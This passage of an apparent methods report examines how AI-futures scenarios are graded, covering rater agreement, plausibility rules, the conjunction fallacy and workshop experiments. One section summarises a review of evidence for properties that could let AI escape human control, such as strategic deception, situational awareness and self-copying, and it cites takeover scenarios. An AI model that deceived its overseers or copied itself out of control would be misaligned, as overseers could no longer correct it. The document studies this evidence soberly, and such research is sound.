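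Another way to get agreement is to replace judgements with rules about the text. *Using Scenarios to Forecast Outcomes of a Refugee Crisis* (Wicke, Dhami and colleagues, 2019) applied such rules to 135 scenarios written by 40 students in Turkey. In early December 2015, the students imagined that Turkey had banned Syrian refugees from entering and described what might happen within six months.

| Criterion | A scenario rates "high" if | Share rated high |
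|---|---|---|
| Completeness | It describes causes and outcomes, considers assumptions and gives background | 56% |
| Context | It refers to at least three areas, such as politics, the economy and security | 60% |
| Plausibility | It explicitly links specific causes to specific outcomes and to the assumptions behind them | 52% |
| Coherence | Its ideas don't contradict one another | 98.5% |
| Order effects | It describes the further effects of every outcome | 62% |

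Such rules leave little to the rater's opinion, but the plausibility rating then measures only whether the writer gave a causal chain, not whether anyone should believe it. A student could have earned a high rating by explaining step by step how the ban would bring back the Ottoman Empire. The coders of the COVID-19 scenarios had the same difficulty.

The coherence rating has a different weakness. It couldn't separate good scenarios from bad ones, because nearly all of them passed. *Scenario generation and scenario quality using the cone of plausibility* (Dhami, Wicke and Önkal, 2022) used the same imagined ban with another writing technique, and again found high ratings for coherence more often than for the other criteria. Coherence is probably more informative for a long AI scenario with dates, budgets and several governments, which has much more room for contradiction than a few paragraphs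 by a student.

It is less clear whether raters treat hopeful and gloomy futures alike. Dhami and colleagues found that quality didn't depend on whether a scenario was a baseline, a best case or a worst case. Önkal and Dhami applied similar criteria to migration scenarios written with the Simple Scenarios Technique and found that quality did differ among the three types. The writing technique may explain the difference in results. In Dhami and colleagues' study, the scenarios people wrote first did better on context and order effects than later ones, perhaps because the writers had used up their best ideas. Graders should therefore check whether the last scenarios in a set are less developed than the first.

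Turkey made the imagined decision a few weeks after the students wrote their scenarios, so Wicke and colleagues could check the students' forecasts. The 40 first scenarios contained 176 forecasts, and 44 per cent came true within the six months. Most of the forecasts were general, which made them more likely to come true. The study didn't test whether highly rated scenarios were more accurate than the others.

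Raters may also misunderstand the question. In a controlled experiment, Derbyshire (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, asked people to assign "probable", "plausible" or "surprising" values to extreme outcomes. The "probable" and "plausible" values didn't differ significantly from each other, but the "surprising" values were different. Foresight researchers insist that a plausible scenario needn't be likely, but people asked about plausibility may still judge likelihood. Schmidt-Scheele (2020), in *The Plausibility of Future Scenarios*, adds that plausibility judgments vary with the method behind the scenario. Graders who call a scenario "plausible" therefore need to state what test they applied.

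### Three raters and the evidence for loss of control

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review by Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), shows how much graders can differ on AI even with a detailed rubric. They rated 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI escape human control. The studies were experiments, not scenarios, but *AI 2027* and the Sable story depend on several of the same properties, including strategic deception and situational awareness (a model's ability to use knowledge of itself and its circumstances, for instance to recognise a test).

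For each property a study covered, three raters asked whether the study measured what it claimed to measure (construct validity), whether it covered the whole property (content validity), and whether its results would hold outside the experiment (external validity). They answered each question with "reasonable", "caution" or "insufficient", and the majority answer became the score. If any score was "insufficient", the study's evidence was rated speculative. Otherwise, the property was rated highly plausible or highly implausible, depending on what the study had found, if at least two scores were "reasonable", and weakly plausible or weakly implausible if fewer were.

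Uuk and colleagues then combined the studies of each property. A "highly" verdict required at least one study at that level and no opposing studies except speculative ones. They treated evenly divided evidence as speculative. They rated six properties as weakly plausible, the ability of AI to copy itself without help as speculative, and situational awareness as weakly implausible. "Plausible" here describes the strength and direction of the evidence, so "weakly plausible" doesn't mean unlikely.

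The review also worked out what a stricter or more generous rater would have concluded. Strict scoring changed five of the six weakly plausible properties to speculative and left only strategic deception unchanged. The verdict on situational awareness varied most, from highly implausible under strict scoring to weakly plausible under generous scoring. Under the rules, strict scoring can produce the more confident verdict if the rater dismisses the studies that found situational awareness, because they don't rule out memorised answers, but keeps the strongest study that didn't find it, since no opposing evidence then remains.

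The generous verdict is harder to derive. Three studies found evidence for situational awareness and three found evidence against it. Even if a generous rater counted the weakest favourable study, the split would still be even, which counts as speculative under the rules. The two raters are hypothetical, and the team used a language model to help explore the alternatives, so the range shows how sensitive the verdict might be rather than how far real raters disagreed.

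The real raters' scores show a different problem. In the strongest study in the review, Phuong and colleagues found that models failed tasks requiring situational awareness.

| Rater | Construct | Content | External | Verdict under the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Reasonable | Caution | Caution | Weakly implausible |
| Second | Reasonable | Reasonable | Caution | Highly implausible |
| Third | Caution | Reasonable | Caution | Weakly implausible |
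| Majority in each column | Reasonable | Reasonable | Caution | Highly implausible |

The scores of two of the three raters each lead to the weaker verdict, but a majority vote on each question leads to the stronger one. That stronger verdict is the only "highly" that any study in the review received, and it depends on the order in which the team combined the scores. A panel that grades scenarios on several criteria could likewise produce a result that most of its members reject.

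The three raters made 75 comparisons like each column of this table. They were unanimous in 45, two of the three agreed in 29, and all three differed in one. Any two raters therefore agreed about 73 per cent of the time. But 79 per cent of all the scores were "caution", and raters who picked scores at random in the same proportions would have agreed 64 per cent of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a common measure of agreement, divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

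(0.729 − 0.642) / (1 − 0.642) ≈ 0.24.

A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean agreement no better than chance. Uuk and colleagues argue that kappa is too pessimistic when most ratings are the same score, so they also report Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. With this method, estimated chance agreement is only 18 per cent and AC1 is 0.67, which counts as substantial agreement.

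Neither figure shows that the raters agreed mostly on "caution", which all three chose in 43 of the 45 unanimous cases. Outside those 43, there were 32 cases in which at least one rater gave a clearly good or bad score, and all three agreed in only two of them. The raters could therefore agree that a study had some weaknesses, but they seldom agreed on which studies were sound or useless.

The conditions also favoured agreement. All three raters list the Future of Life Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI, among their affiliations. They scored independently but had access to the same AI-generated criticisms of the studies. Raters with more varied views might have agreed less.

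### When a detailed story seems likelier than it is

Raters can also agree because the same story persuades them all. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two events together to be more probable than one of them alone. For any events A and B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

"A company loses control of its AI in 2029" is at least as probable as "a company loses control of its AI in 2029 after a rival steals the previous model", because every future that fits the second description also fits the first. But the second gives a cause, which may make it easier to believe.

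The error grows with the number of steps. If a scenario has ten steps and each is 80 per cent likely once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole sequence is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11, or 11 per cent.

A reader who checks a scenario's steps one at a time may find each convincing and accept the ending, though that exact sequence is very unlikely to happen.

Wicke and colleagues cite researchers who warn that imagining less plausible outcomes can make them seem more credible and likely. Adding a second story may not correct this, because another study they cite found that people could then shift their forecasts too far towards the new story. Brookings' *The rise of the futurists* similarly concludes that policymakers who think in possibilities instead of probabilities avoid some errors but remain open to many biases.

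Scenarios can also improve forecasts if people learn the rules of probability with them. In two studies of political forecasting that Wicke and colleagues describe, researchers trained people to imagine several futures, avoid predicting too much change, and keep the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes from adding up to more than 100 per cent. The training made their forecasts more accurate, but it combined several lessons, so the gain can't be credited to imagining futures alone.

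A scenario writer can reply, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, that many paths lead to the same ending. The published path is then only a sample from them. If one step fails, another event may do the same work. Suppose that a substitute appears three times out of four when a step fails. Each step then gets done with a probability of

0.8 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.95,

and the chance of reaching the ending after ten steps rises from 11 to about 60 per cent. If three of the ten steps have no substitute, it is

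0.8³ × 0.95⁷ ≈ 0.36, or 36 per cent.

The reply therefore works for steps that have substitutes. In *AI 2027*, China could stay close behind by stealing a different model or doing better research. But as in the Sable story, no change of plot can replace a premise that every path shares, such as an AI with goals its makers didn't intend, so a grader should ask for most of the evidence on those premises.

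The word "sample" also suggests that the path is typical, but whether it is depends on how the writer chose it. A writer can make a reasonable choice at every step and still end up with an extreme story. If ten independent developments each have a 60 per cent chance of going fast and a 40 per cent chance of going slowly, a writer who picks the likelier option every time will have all ten go fast. On average only six would, and all ten would do so in just 0.6 per cent of cases.

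Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* by repeatedly asking what would happen next, so this risk applies to their method. The risk is smaller if the developments are connected. When faster AI research makes the next advance likely to be fast too, a run of fast steps is much less surprising than in the example. They also ran simulations, which are a good safeguard because they can draw thousands of paths without always choosing the most likely step.

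### Whether scenarios improve judgement

Companies use scenarios partly to reduce overconfidence, but early experiments, all with students, had mixed results. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) reports that business students in a 1993 experiment gave wider ranges for their forecasts after using scenarios. In a 1996 experiment, psychology students became more confident in their forecasts than a control group. Meissner and Wulf found in 2013 that scenarios reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when only the wording of a choice changes. Their students also rated their own decisions as better, but those ratings don't show whether the decisions improved.

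Phadnis and colleagues studied the question in real planning, through day-long workshops at a state transport department, an ocean port and a federal transport agency in the United States. Invited experts judged investments in roads, railways and ports over 30 years, knowing that the host agency would consider their advice. Each expert first answered a questionnaire and then received one of three or four scenarios, chosen at random within each type of employer. In groups, the experts discussed their scenario and rated how useful each investment would be in it. They answered the same questionnaire at the end of the morning, and again at the end of the afternoon, after hearing about the other scenarios.

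At the port, the experts had changed 70 per cent of their judgements by the end of the day, revising either the advice or their confidence in it. Average confidence rose only from 0.811 to 0.814, on a scale where 1 means certainty. Scenarios made some experts more confident and others less, so they can't be relied on to reduce overconfidence.

The effect of the first half of the day is more worrying for anyone who publishes a single scenario. When experts changed their judgement of an investment that was useful in their scenario, 63 per cent of the changes were in its favour, compared with 47 per cent of all changes. When the investment was wasteful in their scenario, 69 per cent of the changes were against it, compared with 53 per cent overall. The scenarios were assigned at random, so the experts had no special reason to expect the future they read about. Readers of one vivid AI scenario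 may likewise start to favour policies that suit it, regardless of how likely it is.

Experts who had been certain of a judgement changed it only about half as often as the group as a whole. Certainty may make people resist a scenario, but a simpler explanation is that someone who already supports an investment with full confidence can change only by becoming less favourable.

At the federal agency, 27 experts each chose strategies for 13 kinds of infrastructure. The share of choices for the least flexible strategy, a commitment to specific projects, fell from 65 per cent before the workshop to 50 per cent afterwards. Planners hope for this kind of shift towards flexibility when the future is uncertain. But the statistical test treated the 351 choices as independent, although each expert made 13 of them, so the result is less certain than it looks.

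None of the workshops had a control group, because the agencies needed everyone's advice. Some people would have changed their answers anyway, either because they had spent a day discussing the questions with colleagues or because they were answering them a second time. The experiments measured whether judgements changed and in which direction, but they couldn't show whether the new judgements were better, since the investments were meant to last for decades.

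Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023), in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, call for many more experiments. Researchers have counted 23 ways to create scenarios and tested few of them. Some scholars object that an experiment isolates one cause, while a scenario exercise depends on its participants, organisation and topic. Derbyshire and colleagues reply that doctors test a drug on its own even if patients recover best with other help too. They want experiments to accompany case studies, and recommend testing the same idea with different groups and methods instead of expecting exact replication.

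They illustrate this with the conjunction fallacy. The 1993 experiment had suggested that scenarios widen people's forecasts because stories make extreme outcomes seem more probable. Neither the workshops nor a later experiment by Derbyshire and colleagues supported this explanation. The workshops are an indirect test, though, because they measured confidence in advice, not the range of a forecast. For example, an expert can become less sure how much freight will arrive in 2040 and still be certain that the port needs a new railway.

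An experiment could separate the effect of a scenario's story from that of its arguments. Some officials would read *AI 2027*, others *AI as Normal Technology*, and others a plain list of the claims in one of them. All would answer the same questions about dates, dangers and policies before reading, just afterwards and again some months later. If the story changed more minds than a list of its claims did, the difference would come from the storytelling.

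### What a grader can check in the text

Most criteria for judging a published scenario combine a question any careful reader can answer with one whose answer depends on the grader's beliefs about AI, governments or readers.

| Criterion | What a reader can check | What depends on the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Whether each main step has a stated cause and some evidence | Whether that cause would be enough |
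| Internal consistency | Whether dates, numbers and stated assumptions conflict | Whether a character with those motives would act that way |
| Visible driving uncertainties | Which open questions the work names, and which alternatives it follows | Whether those questions decide the outcome |
| Challenge | Whom the work addresses, and how it departs from expectations that surveys or plans record | Whether its reasons should change the reader's mind |
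| Traceability | Whether the assumptions, calculations and reasons for the choice of story are public | How much explanation an outsider needs |
| Differentiation | Which causes each scenario in the set uses | Whether the differences matter |

Ratings of traceability depend least on the rater's beliefs about AI. Raters who disagree about whether or when superintelligence will arrive can still confirm that the Centre for Future Generations published four exclusion rules and that these leave 210 combinations. Many findings about consistency are almost as secure. For example, a score given as 2 in an annex and 3 in the scenario itself is a mistake however AI develops.

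Plausibility ratings depend most on the grader. Someone who thinks AI will soon do most alignment research may believe that three months is enough for the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, while another person may see no reason to. More expertise might not resolve such disagreements. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI timelines and risk.

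Of the 43 grades in the preceding sections, 26 are "partly met" and only one is "not met". Seven of the eight plausibility grades are "partly met", so they barely distinguish the works, and readers learn more from the reasons given beside them. No second grader has checked any of the 43 grades. A useful check would be to have people from opposing camps grade the same work separately and publish both results, without a majority vote that hides their differences.

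Until someone does this, low grades are safest when they rest on something the writers concede, because a grader can then count it as a gap without holding any particular view of AI. *AI 2027* calls its own assumptions about alignment optimistic, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government has neglected the resilience their case for safety depends on.
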